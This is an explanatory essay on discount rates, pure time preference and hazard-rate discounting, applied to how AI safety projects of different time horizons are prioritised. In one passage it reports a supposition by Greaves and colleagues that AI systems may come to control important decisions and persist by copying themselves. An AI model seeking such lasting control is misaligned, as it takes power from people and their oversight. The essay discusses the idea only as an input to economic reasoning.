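# Discounting for Forecast Uncertainty and the Priorities of AI Safety

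## Discount rates, and the AI safety choices they bear on

Discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than an equal one today. Governments do it when they compare the cost of building a flood barrier now with the damage it will prevent over the next century. People defend discounting on two grounds. Some hold that welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. Others argue only that predictions about the further future are more likely to be wrong and so deserve less weight, which is called epistemic discounting. The philosopher Derek Parfit treated these as separate questions in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*.

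The distinction matters for AI safety because its projects produce benefits at very different times. Some protect people from systems already in use. Others aim to avert a catastrophe that might come within years or decades, and a few concern the laws and values people will live under centuries from now. These projects compete for the same money and researchers, and the choice of discount rate can decide which ones get priority.

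### Discount factors and rates

The discount factor, D(t), is the weight, usually between 0 and 1, that a decision-maker gives now to a cost or benefit t years ahead. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defines it as the largest amount of goods worth giving up today for one more unit of goods in t years. If a society would give up at most 0.6 units today, D(t) is 0.6.

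The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which the factor falls. If the rate r is the same every year, then

D(t) = 1 / (1 + r)^t

and many papers use the nearly identical e^(−rt). Each year's cut applies to whatever the year before left, so modest rates do enormous things over long periods:

| Years ahead | D(t) at 1% | D(t) at 3% | D(t) at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
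| 50 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.052 | 0.0076 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.0027 | 0.00006 |

Over ten years, the weights given by the three rates differ by about a third. Over two hundred years, they differ by a factor of more than two thousand. Parfit compared an effect next year with an equal one in 200 years and wrote that, at 5%, the first counts for more than a thousand times as much. His figure was cautious, since the ratio is 1.05^199, or about 16,000.

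### Expected value

The effects of an action are rarely certain, so comparing projects also requires a way to handle chance. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. The paper then applies the same method to the number of future people. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century, the expected number is at least 100 trillion.

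If the future holds 100 trillion lives, tiny changes in the probability of extinction matter a great deal. Greaves and colleagues take an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defence could cut this century's risk of an extinction-level impact from one in a million to one in two million. Half a millionth of 100 trillion is 50 million lives, at $400 each. They also calculate that if £1 billion of AI grants lowered the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 0.001%, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with roughly four if it went to the best conventional charities. The 0.001% is an unmeasured supposition. But the results depend more strikingly on the discount rate, which they set at zero for welfare. A hundred million lives a year for a billion years makes 10^17 lives. Discounted at 1% a year, the same stream adds up to only about ten billion, a ten-millionth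 of that total, however long it runs.

Expected value calculations can also account for doubt through the probabilities they use. Someone unsure that a grant will work can lower its probability of success and leave the discount rate unchanged. Also applying a discount rate for the same doubt would count it twice. This is easy to do by accident because uncertainty about distant effects takes more than one form. For instance, a later event may wipe out the benefit, or the estimate of the benefit may be too noisy to trust very far.

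### The Ramsey formula: discounting money, discounting welfare

Economists who want a discount rate for money usually start from the Ramsey formula:

r = δ + ηg

The equation is named after Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on how much a society should save began the modern approach, though Beard and Kaczmarek note in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that the equation does not appear in Ramsey's paper. On the left, r is the discount rate for consumption, meaning goods and services valued in money. On the right, δ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight only because it comes later. The yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly the welfare from an extra pound falls as people get richer. If η is 0, an extra pound brings the same welfare to a rich person as to a poor one. If η is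 1, a person with twice as much to spend gets half the welfare from the same pound.

The product ηg therefore discounts for future people's greater wealth. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people in fifty years will be about 2.7 times as rich. An extra pound will then do them 37% as much good as it would do someone today if η is 1, and 14% as much if η is 2. That is a good reason to discount their pounds, even if we care about them as much as we care about people today.

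Kelleher's *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (2024) explains both kinds of rate as hurdles. A policy that gives up one unit of welfare this year must yield at least 1 + δ units next year to count as an improvement. A policy that costs a pound must clear the higher hurdle r, because the people who receive the return will be richer. Where the benefit is itself welfare, such as a year of healthy life or freedom from pain, the ηg term drops out and only δ remains. Greaves and colleagues test intuitions about δ with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from it in a hundred. They think one should clearly save the two. A δ of 1% gives the opposite answer, because over the extra ninety years it cuts the weight of each later victim to about 0.41 of the earlier victim's.

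HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, uses two discount rates in its February guidance, *Discounting* (2026). The standard rate is 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1.0% for catastrophic risk, and 2.0% for the wealth effect (η of 1 times growth of 2%). The rate for effects on health and life is 1.5%, because the ministry leaves out the wealth effect on the ground that an extra year of life is worth no less to people with higher incomes. An effect thirty years away is multiplied by 0.36 at the standard rate and 0.64 at the health rate. The ministry adds the 0.5% and the 1.0% together under the heading "time preference", although the 1.0% reflects a chance of disaster and would apply even if nobody were impatient.

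*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the ministry, has since recommended cutting the standard rate to 3%, made up of a 2% risk-free rate and 1% for the risk that a project's benefits will rise and fall with the economy. The Treasury said it would make the cut, as the radio station WDEZ reported, and on 28 October it updated its appraisal manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), for the new approach. The review also advised dropping the separate health rate. Analysts would instead convert health into money, let its monetary value rise by about 2% a year, and discount at the common rate. Freeman and Groom say this makes no material difference to the answer. A low discount rate on a benefit and a rising value for it therefore express the same judgment, so a quoted rate means little unless readers know what it applies to.

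The recommendation closest to AI safety is Freeman and Groom's proposed rate of only 1.5% for projects that help most when society is doing worst, such as preparing for pandemics. The rate is low because help is worth more to people whom a disaster has made poor. AI is not among their examples, but work to prevent an AI catastrophe fits the description, and the usual assumption that later people will be richer fails in the futures such work is meant to address.

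### Three kinds of AI safety work

Work on present harms deals with AI systems now in use, such as by finding bias in software that screens job applicants, stopping fraud with cloned voices, and keeping chatbots from giving dangerous advice to people in distress. Its effects arrive soon, and people can check them. Work on catastrophe tries to lower the chance that more capable AI causes a disaster, up to human extinction, within years or decades. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities or look for training methods that keep a system under human control. The third kind of work tries to shape institutions or values for later centuries, for example through constitutional protections that would stop a government from using AI to make its rule permanent.

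People already use timing to argue about which of these priorities should come first. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the reasoning of speakers on AI risk into chains of claims, reports that two speakers argued for putting today's severe problems first because, if the risk is centuries away, present actions are unlikely to affect it and future people will be better placed to act. Five speakers argued that other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens, are more credible than an AI takeover, and that attention to extinction crowds out more concrete AI harms. These counts are too small to show how common either view is, but they do show that beliefs about timing and beliefs about credibility can lead to the same conclusion. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that doubts about speculative future threats also affect priorities outside AI safety,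 by strengthening the case for spending on poverty, global health and climate change.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs the faster growth that advanced AI might bring against the risk that it ends humanity, and shows that the discount rate alone can reverse the conclusion. Without discounting, a future in which humans never die out has infinite value and any future that ends in extinction has finite value, so no burst of growth can make up for extinction. With a positive discount rate, early gains may outweigh the loss, even if extinction is certain to follow eventually. The first result assumes that humanity could otherwise survive forever. If humanity will end at some point anyway, both futures have finite value, and the comparison depends on how large the gains are and how many years humanity loses by dying out sooner.

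### How soon the event comes, and how long the difference lasts

People often call work on AI catastrophe "long-term", but the term can mean two things. It can refer to the time until the event the work tries to influence, or to how long the world stays different because the work succeeded. An AI catastrophe could be ten years away, and its effects could last for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Someone who cares only about people now alive therefore has reason to worry about it, and so does someone who cares mostly about the year 5000.

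The duration can be long because some conditions tend to persist once the world enters them. Greaves and colleagues compare this to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green, but that stays put if it drops into a hole. Extinction is the clearest example. They argue that advanced AI could produce other lasting states, since AI systems may come to control important decisions and, unlike people, can outlast any piece of hardware by being copied. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney says that to exploit this persistence, one must aim for a state that is better than the alternative and make it noticeably more likely, and both states must tend to last. The alternative must last because if the world would soon have reached the good state anyway, pushing it there early gains only a few years.

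Ordinary discounting treats a project's start date and its duration very differently. Suppose a project adds one unit of welfare a year, starting T years from now and lasting L years. At a constant discount rate r, its total weight is (e^(−rT) − e^(−r(T+L))) / r, or L if r is zero.

| Difference begins | Difference lasts | Weight at 0% | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in 10 years | 20 years | 20 | 16 | 7.7 |
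| in 10 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 | 90 | 12 |
| in 100 years | 20 years | 20 | 6.7 | 0.09 |
| in 100 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 | 37 | 0.13 |

At a 0% discount rate, the weight given to a difference depends only on how long it lasts. At 5%, making it last fifty times longer raises its weight by only a little over half, while moving its start from 10 years away to 100 cuts its weight about ninetyfold. With a high discount rate on welfare, a near-term catastrophe therefore still looks serious, but for nearly the same reasons as any other near-term disaster.

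There is no reason to expect uncertainty about forecasts to follow this pattern. Predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years is much harder than predicting that humanity, once extinct, will still be extinct in a thousand years. Yet a discount for uncertainty that grows automatically with time would reduce the weight of the second prediction far more than the first.

This doubt goes back at least to 1903, when G. E. Moore wrote in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, that nobody who weighs effects rationally would be guided by "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most". Tarsney calls the passage a concise statement of the case against giving priority to the far future, but notes that Moore had a different purpose. Moore was concerned with a gap in ordinary moral reasoning. To say that one act is even probably better than another,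 we have to assume that the later effects we can't foresee will not reverse the balance of those we can. He tentatively defended this assumption on the grounds that an act's effects spread out and thin with time, until in most cases "it will be all the same a hundred years hence".

That is plausible for most acts, including many attempts to shape later centuries. Later parliaments repeal laws, and neighbouring countries often adopt a good one on their own. Under Tarsney's conditions, both shorten the time for which the original law makes a difference. The claim is much less plausible for extinction, whose effects do not fade.

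## Pure time preference and the climate discount rate debate

Moore's "all the same a hundred years hence" is a forecast about how long the effects of an act will last. Someone could accept it and still think a death in 2500 is just as bad as a death tomorrow. Parfit's argument against discounting begins by separating forecasts about an act's effects from judgments about how much those effects matter.

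### Parfit's case against discounting for time

Parfit rejects the common argument that we should discount remote effects because they are less likely to occur. He accepts that predictions about the further future are often less likely to be correct, but argues that this is no reason to give a correct prediction less weight because of its date, which is a separate question.

His example is death from escaped radiation. At 5% a year, he writes, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (The ratio is actually about 285 million and takes roughly 425 years to reach a billion, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) Someone may well worry less about a leak four centuries from now because people may have found a cure by then, but that is a claim about medicine, which others can dispute. If we put the chance that people will still lack a cure at 10%, a leak that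 would otherwise kill a billion people has an expected toll of 100 million. At a 5% discount rate, the same billion deaths count only as much as three or four deaths next year.

Parfit has two objections to letting time stand in for probability. The first is that it misstates our reason, because we say that later deaths matter less when we mean that they are less likely. Multiplying by 0.3 gives the same answer for either reason, but the reason determines when the number should change. If researchers showed that no cure was possible, someone discounting for probability would give those distant deaths more weight, while someone discounting for time would have no reason to.

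His second and, he thinks, greater objection is that the two kinds of discount do not always coincide. Predictions do not become less reliable by a fixed percentage each year, and many become more likely to be true at later dates. A waste canister with a 1% chance of leaking each year has a 63% chance of having leaked within a century, and a 99% chance within five centuries. The forecast that somebody will have built an AI system with a particular ability also becomes more likely to be true over time. A planner who discounts such predictions by a few percent a year for uncertainty adjusts them in the wrong direction.

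Parfit uses the same two objections against the economic arguments for discounting. One argument is that people can invest an early benefit, so they lose the return if it is delayed. Parfit agrees, but only for benefits that can be invested. If a government builds an airport over beautiful countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it every year from then on, and they could not have invested next year's enjoyment. Parfit also considers a policy that may cause genetic deformities, where the government plans to pay each affected child a fixed sum. At a 5% return, it must set aside nearly all of that sum now for a deformity next year and about 38% of it for one in twenty years. The later deformity is cheaper to compensate but just as bad. If the government will never pay, perhaps because nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused, this reason for discounting no longer applies, though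 a planner who had built it into a yearly rate might not notice.

Parfit concludes that a discount rate could at most be a crude rule of thumb. He points out that we also tend to live near the people to whom we owe the most, yet nobody proposes to discount effects by n percent per yard. A single rate also tempts people to choose whichever number suits their cause. The editors of Parfit's *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), a shorter version of the essay, remarked that conservationists may want a steep rate to stop a dam, whose benefits come slowly, and a low one to save scarce resources for later generations.

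Parfit returned to the subject with the economist Tyler Cowen in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They ask readers to imagine turning twenty-one and learning that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert. A planner in Cleopatra's Egypt who discounted welfare at 1% a year would have counted one death then as worse than 700 million deaths today.

### Arguments for a positive δ

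Most moral philosophers side with Parfit, though a few, such as Kian Mintz-Woo, defend a positive rate. Economists are more divided, and some of their arguments are better than Parfit's brief replies suggest.

One argument for pure time preference appeals to democracy. If most voters care less about the further future, a government that ignores them looks paternalistic. Parfit answers that a democrat can believe the majority should decide without believing that it is right. A majority's support for an aggressive war would not show that the war was justified. Parfit's answer is correct, but it addresses voters rather than the officials who have to carry out their wishes, and many economists see themselves as advising those officials. Beard and Kaczmarek describe how the approach these economists take infers δ, the rate of pure time preference, from people's behaviour, using the long-term interest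 rate at which the marginal saver is indifferent between saving and borrowing. But the people whose saving sets that rate are mostly planning for themselves and their families, and people born in 2150 cannot lend or borrow today.

A positive δ also gives unequal weight to people who are alive now. *"Future generations" are already here* (2012), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, illustrates this with a rate of 3% and generations 25 years apart. A policy that gives less weight to later-born people then values the lifetime welfare of those aged 50 or more about twice as highly as that of their children, and four times as highly as that of their grandchildren. *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (Eden, 2023) shows that, under standard assumptions, how to treat future generations and how to treat different age groups are the same question, so caring more about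 the future means caring less about the elderly.

Economists have kept δ above zero mainly because they worry about excessive sacrifice. If δ were zero, critics argue, any small benefit that lasts long enough could justify any sacrifice today. The Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern* quotes an example from William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built one of the first models of the economics of climate change. In it, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. At the near-zero rate that Nicholas Stern used in a review for the British government, it would be worth paying 15% of the world's current yearly consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove the wrinkle. Nordhaus called this completely absurd.

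The figure comes from adding up a tiny loss over a very long time. With Stern's η of 1, economic growth raises the yearly loss and lowers the welfare value of each pound in the same proportion, so only δ discounts it. At a δ of 0.1%, a loss that continues forever adds up to a thousand times one year's loss, or about 10% of a year's output. The two-century delay reduces this by less than a fifth. The result therefore depends on being sure that the loss will begin in 2200 and never stop. The example may feel absurd partly because of doubt about that forecast, since nobody could know such a thing.

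Parfit replies that the argument misdescribes our belief that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for later ones. He imagines that we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, with the same sacrifice. A limit on sacrifice then gives no reason to prevent the minor one instead, but a discount rate can imply that we should.

A sharper version concerns saving. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a person who does not mind when they consume and who can always earn a return by waiting. Such a person would keep investing and "grow fabulously rich while living in abject poverty". In Ramsey's theory η acts as a brake on this, but the brake can be weak. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, examined a simple economy in which every pound saved earns a fixed return ρ. Under the Ramsey formula, consumption should then grow at (ρ − δ)/η a year. Output grows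 at sρ, where s is the share of it that people save, so the best share is

s = (ρ − δ) / (ηρ)

With a return of 4% and Stern's values of δ = 0.1% and η = 1, people should save 97.5% of everything they produce, which is more than any government could ask for. Raising δ to 1.5% lowers the share only to 62.5%, while keeping δ at 0.1% and raising η to 2 lowers it to 49%. If the problem is that poorer people today are giving up too much for richer people later, raising η addresses it more directly than raising δ.

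### Caring more about our own descendants

Stern, who rejects pure time preference, thought that one ethical argument for a positive δ had some force. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, the next generation consists of our children, and each later generation is more distantly related to us, so perhaps we may give each generation a little less weight than the one before. Parfit accepts some of this but thinks the decline should level off, because it's hard to see why effects on the sixteenth generation should concern us less than effects on the fifteenth. He also thinks we shouldn't discount grave harms this way. If fallout from American nuclear tests will kill several people, it would be wrong for the government to move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the dead will be foreigners.

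The philosopher Andreas Mogensen defends the argument in *The only ethical argument for positive δ* (2019). He accepts the usual objection that a person's date of birth cannot affect their moral status, but points out that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower status. He also rejects Parfit's exception for grave harms. He argues that it may be permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but that the case against doing so is much stronger if the one is your own child.

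Mogensen's view on levelling off is close to Parfit's. What we owe our descendants because of kinship is added to the concern we owe everybody. This addition can shrink to nothing, but a remote descendant can never count for less than a stranger living now. A constant δ eventually breaks this rule. Economists like a constant δ because a falling one leads a society to make plans that it can foresee its successors will want to undo. Mogensen replies that those successors are different people with different children, so we should not expect them to agree with us.

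At 1.5% a year, one life now counts for as much as 1,710 lives in 500 years. Mogensen argues that anyone who accepts this for reasons of kinship must also be willing to put one member of their own group ahead of 1,710 living strangers. He thinks this takes "an excessive degree of clan loyalty".

Kinship also doesn't cover many of the people whom policy affects. The poor of distant countries are strangers to a citizen of a rich country, and their descendants in 2200 will be too, so kinship gives that citizen no reason to favour development aid now over protecting those descendants from climate change. Mogensen answers that no one is a stranger to humanity as a whole. He imagines two parents, each with a child among three drowning people. The parents can save exactly two of the three, and only by working together. Together they should save their children, even though neither parent has any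 personal reason to prefer the other's child to the third person. In the same way, he argues, everyone now alive may together favour the next generation when deciding about climate change, dangerous biotechnology or AI. But the 1,710 test still applies. Mogensen concedes that we might have discovered human beings living on other planets, and that the accident that there are none shouldn't justify a steeper discount.

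The kinship argument supports a discount factor with a floor. Someone who counts their own generation ten times as heavily as strangers may let the weight of later generations fall to a tenth, but no lower. A constant rate of 1.5% reduces that weight to a tenth in about 155 years and to less than a millionth after a thousand years. Mogensen also thinks that favouring our own generation over our descendants is optional, so people who put their descendants first do nothing wrong.

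Beard and Kaczmarek defend a positive δ on grounds of fairness. Later people will probably be richer, and no generation can send help back to earlier ones, so it seems fair to leave later generations some of the work of solving later problems. Parfit objected that some future people will be poor, and that their contemporaries' wealth is no reason to discount their welfare. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that those rich contemporaries should be the ones to help. Helping today's poor would have been a heavy sacrifice for a wealthy Victorian, whereas a present-day billionaire could help them and remain extremely well off. This reply works for ordinary poverty in a world that is getting richer, but it fails if a disaster ruins everyone at once or causes extinction, because there would be no richer contemporaries to help.

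### Adding up welfare without end

The last defence of a positive δ is mathematical. If δ is zero, an endless future has infinite value under almost any policy, so we cannot rank policies by their totals. Ramsey got round this by assuming a maximum possible level of enjoyment, which he called bliss, and adding up how far each year falls short of it. This only works if such a maximum exists. In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved more generally that no numerical score for infinite streams of welfare can both rise whenever one generation gains and none loses, and stay the same whenever two generations swap welfare levels.

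This is a real problem for complete impartiality, but a poor argument for 1.5%. Any δ above zero makes the total finite, even a millionth of a percent, so the need for a finite total doesn't determine how large δ should be. We also don't need time preference to get a finite total, because we can account for the risk of extinction, as Stern did. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that humanity ends, a steady stream of welfare has an expected total of about a thousand years' worth.

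### Stern against Nordhaus

The British government's 2006 Stern Review called for deep cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions starting almost immediately, while most economic models recommended a gradual start. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, found that the Review's recommendations depended decisively on a near-zero discount rate. The table splits Stern's and Nordhaus's rates into the parts of the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg, and adds two hybrids that swap their values of δ. The weights are e^(−rt).

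| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Weight of £1 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.25 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.06 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 0.017 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 0.004 |

A pound of damage a century away therefore weighs about sixty times as much for Stern as for Nordhaus. Assuming constant rates exaggerates the gap somewhat. Growth slows in Nordhaus's model, and in a 2008 book he put the average discount rate over the century at 4%, which cuts the difference to about thirteenfold.

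The hybrid rows suggest that pure time preference was a smaller part of the debate than people usually remember. Differences in δ account for a factor of about four at 100 years, and differences in η and growth for a factor of about fifteen. Nordhaus made a similar point. When he kept Stern's δ of 0.1% and raised η to 3 to bring the discount rate back in line with market returns, his model recommended roughly the same carbon price as it had originally.

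Beard and Kaczmarek recount how Stern and his co-author Chris Taylor replied by applying an η of 3 to people alive today. At that value, an extra pound does 5³, or 125, times as much good for someone with a fifth of a rich person's resources as it does for the rich person, so moving money from rich to poor would be worthwhile even if 99% of it were lost on the way. Stern and Taylor asked whether Nordhaus favoured enormous redistribution within the current generation. Beard and Kaczmarek think both sides were using the wrong parameter to express a moral judgement, since η describes how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines, which researchers can measure. That may be too simple, because economists also use η to express how much they dislike inequality.

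For benefits measured in welfare, where only δ counts, Stern gives four times as much weight as Nordhaus to those 100 years away and more than a thousand times as much to those 500 years away. But Stern's δ reflects uncertainty rather than pure time preference. He thought it was indefensible to give people less weight for being born later, and he set δ at 0.1% to allow for the chance that humanity will no longer exist. In the terms of this report, Stern has a δ of zero and a hazard rate of 0.1%.

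That hazard rate implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, which is not especially small. Beard and Kaczmarek note that it would make a person more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash. They also stress that such a rate should cover only the background risk, which the decision at hand cannot change. Any risk that extinction-prevention work removes must therefore be counted as a benefit of that work, not included in the discount rate.

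### What economists recommend and what governments use

Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). They asked each one to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects with consequences for later generations. The experts recommended a risk-free discount rate, gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable with, and estimated each part of the Ramsey formula.

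The experts' recommended discount rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a mean of 2.27% and a median of 2%. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, so they agreed far more than the Stern–Nordhaus debate would suggest. For δ, the mean was 1.1% and the median 0.5%, but the most common answer was zero. Putting the average answers for δ, η and growth into the Ramsey formula gives a rate of about 3.4%, well above the mean recommendation of 2.27%, and most of the experts did not follow the formula when they chose their rate.

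The survey is good evidence of what specialists would advise, but weaker evidence of what δ ought to be. Knowing a lot about growth rates does not make someone an authority on how much a person born in 2300 should count. Parfit's reply to the argument from democracy also applies to a majority of economists.

Governments have moved between similar rates. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, required US agencies to calculate everything at both 3%, based on the real return on government bonds, and 7%, based on the average pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 the office replaced both with a main rate of 2%, mostly by repeating the bond calculation with recent figures. In January 2025 an executive order directed the office to withdraw the new version and reinstate the old one. A benefit 100 years away has a weight of 0.14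 at 2% and 0.0009 at 7%. Two changes of administration therefore raised the value of a benefit to people in the 2120s by a factor of up to 150 and then reversed the increase, with no argument about whether those people matter less.

Britain's standard rate has been steadier, at 3.5% from 2003 until this year's decision to cut it to 3%. Under the 2003 scheme, the rate was 3.5% for the first thirty years, then fell in stages to 2% after 125 years and 1% after 300. The Treasury used lower rates for the distant future to allow for uncertainty about the discount rate itself, rather than to suggest that impatience wears off. It was following an argument by the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman.

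### Averaging the factors and not the rates

Weitzman argued in 1998 that when nobody knows the right discount rate, we should average the possible discount factors, because we want to know how much a future pound is worth today. Suppose that the return on investment over the coming centuries will be either 1% or 7% a year, with equal chances, and will stay constant. Weitzman thought it would be a mistake to discount at the average rate, 4%.

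At 1%, a pound in 100 years is worth e^(−1), or 0.368, today. At 7% it is worth e^(−7), or 0.0009. Each case has a 50% chance, so the expected value is 0.184. The effective rate R(t) is the single rate that would give this answer:

R(t) = −(1/t) × ln[½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.07t)]

| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
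| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.050 | 0.0000000008 | 0.025 | 1.2% |

Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give 0.018 at 100 years, a tenth of the correct expected value. The effective rate falls because the 7% case eventually contributes almost nothing to the average, leaving half the discount factor from the 1% case. For long periods R(t) is therefore close to 1% + (ln 2)/t, and the second term approaches zero as t grows. Compared with a known rate of 1%, uncertainty about the rate roughly halves the weight given to the distant future, but this reduction does not compound each year.

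Weitzman later tried this on real disagreement. In *Gamma Discounting* (2001) he asked 2,160 economists for the rate they would use for climate projects, and got a mean of about 4% with a standard deviation of about 3%. If the answers follow a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the rate to apply in year t is

μ / (1 + tσ²/μ)

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. It starts at 4% and falls to 1.2% after a century and to 0.5% after three.

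The main objection came from the French economist Christian Gollier in 2004. Weitzman had asked what a future pound is worth today. Gollier asked the seemingly equivalent question of what a pound invested today will be worth in the future. After 100 years it will have grown to £2.72 at 1% or £1,097 at 7%. The average is about £550, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3%. Gollier's effective rate rises towards the highest possible rate over time, while Weitzman's falls towards the lowest, so the two methods could rank the same pair of century-long projects in opposite orders.

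Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010 by accounting for how rich people will be under each rate of return, which neither calculation does. If investments earn 7% for a century, people at the end will be very wealthy and an extra pound will mean much less to them than it would after a century at 1%. Once each pound is weighted by the welfare it brings, both methods give the same rate, which falls towards the lowest possible value. So Weitzman's conclusion holds, though his original reason for it was incomplete.

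The argument for a declining discount rate requires uncertainty about the return to persist. If the return were drawn afresh every year, with equal chances of 1% and 7%, good and bad years would mostly cancel out and the effective rate would stay at about 3.96% over any horizon. The low rate dominates in the long run only if returns might stay low. Real interest rates do drift for decades at a time, which gives some support for a declining rate, but nobody has three hundred years of reliable data on how persistent these movements are.

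Weitzman's use of a survey of economists raises a further difficulty. Some of the spread in their answers reflects different forecasts of growth and returns, which time could settle. The rest reflects different views about δ, and no future observation will settle whether Parfit or Nordhaus was right. One can still average the discount factors by treating each view as having some chance of being correct, though philosophers dispute whether it makes sense to weigh rival moral views against each other. Someone who splits their confidence evenly between a δ of zero and a δ of 1.5% would then give welfare 500 years away about half the weight of welfare today. Averaging the two rates, to get 0.75%, would give it about a fortieth of the weight of welfare today.

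## Discounting for the chance that a benefit is wiped out

Stern's 0.1% a year stood for the chance that humanity will die out before a climate policy pays off. Other events can cancel a benefit too. A sea wall meant to protect a town in 2150 does no good if everyone has moved away by 2120. If such an event has the same chance r of happening each year, the probability that it still has not happened after t years is (1 − r)^t, which for small r is very nearly

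D(t) = e^(−rt)

Here r is the hazard rate. At 0.1% a year, a benefit's weight halves after about 690 years. The average wait for the event is 1/r years, and a steady benefit that would otherwise last forever is worth 1/r years of that benefit.

| Hazard rate per year | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years | Half the weight is gone after | An endless steady benefit counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
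| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 69 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 690 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 6,900 years | 10,000 years |
| 0.0001% | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 690,000 years | 1 million years |

Unlike pure time preference, a hazard rate differs from one benefit to another. If everyone leaves a town, its sea wall becomes useless, but a vaccine keeps its value. Estimating a hazard rate therefore requires first specifying the benefit and the events that would cancel it.

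### Which events belong in the rate

Kian Mintz-Woo's defence of a positive discount rate on welfare rests on hazards of this kind. An early version of his argument, *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons* (2013, published under the spelling Minz Woo), started from everyday cases of responsibility. Someone who calls in sick is responsible for a colleague's extra work, less responsible if their boss has to stay late over a report they did not know was urgent, and less again if the boss's partner is angry about a cancelled date. Mintz-Woo concluded that we can rationally leave out effects for which we have next to no responsibility. These include many distant effects, because society may rebuild itself so radically that today's policies have trivial or quite different results.

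That argument would also let a driver disregard a 1% risk of killing a pedestrian because the death is unlikely, which would be wrong. Expected value already gives a 1% chance of a death a hundredth of the weight of a certain death. Discounting it again on the grounds that people bear less responsibility for unlikely harms counts the same uncertainty twice.

Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, dropped responsibility and derived the discount from expected value instead. A planner may discount for an event, he argues, if it meets two conditions:

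- The event lies outside the model that the planner uses to compare policies, so its probability does not depend on which policy they choose.
- Once the event has happened, the policies under comparison are equally good from then on.

The reason is simple subtraction. Let q be the chance that the event has happened by some future date, and let a and b be the value that policies A and B produce at that date if it has not. In the worlds where the event has happened, A and B have the same value, whatever that is, so it cancels out:

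V(A) − V(B) = (1 − q)(a − b)

With a constant hazard rate r, 1 − q is e^(−rt). Suppose a sea wall would save 100 life-years a century from now, and there is a 9.5% chance that humanity will have died out by then for unrelated reasons. The wall's expected benefit is then 90.5 life-years.

Few events pass the test of leaving the policies equally good. A climate model doesn't include a plague unrelated to the climate, but climate policy may affect the size of the population, and a plague kills fewer people in a smaller population. The policies are therefore not equally good after the plague, so the planner has to model it explicitly.

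Mintz-Woo counts three kinds of event that could wipe out the benefits of climate policy. He borrows Stern's rate of 0.1% a year for extinction from causes other than climate change. He adds 0.01% each for the chance that humanity leaves Earth and the chance that people stay but live in ways that climate policy no longer affects, such as under domes. The total is 0.12% a year, which halves the weight of a benefit after about 580 years. He calls the figures tentative and says they would be very different for other policies. He cites Dasgupta's warning that nobody knows the probabilities of such events more than 100 to 200 years ahead, and is unsure whether a planner may keep using the same rate after that.

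### Replies to Parfit and Broome

Parfit objected that discounting for time when we mean probability misstates our moral view. Mintz-Woo answers that the weight we give a future benefit now is not a claim about moral worth. A bet that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails is worth £5 now, even though it never pays £5. Similarly, giving a future person's welfare a weight of 0.9 does not imply that she has less moral worth.

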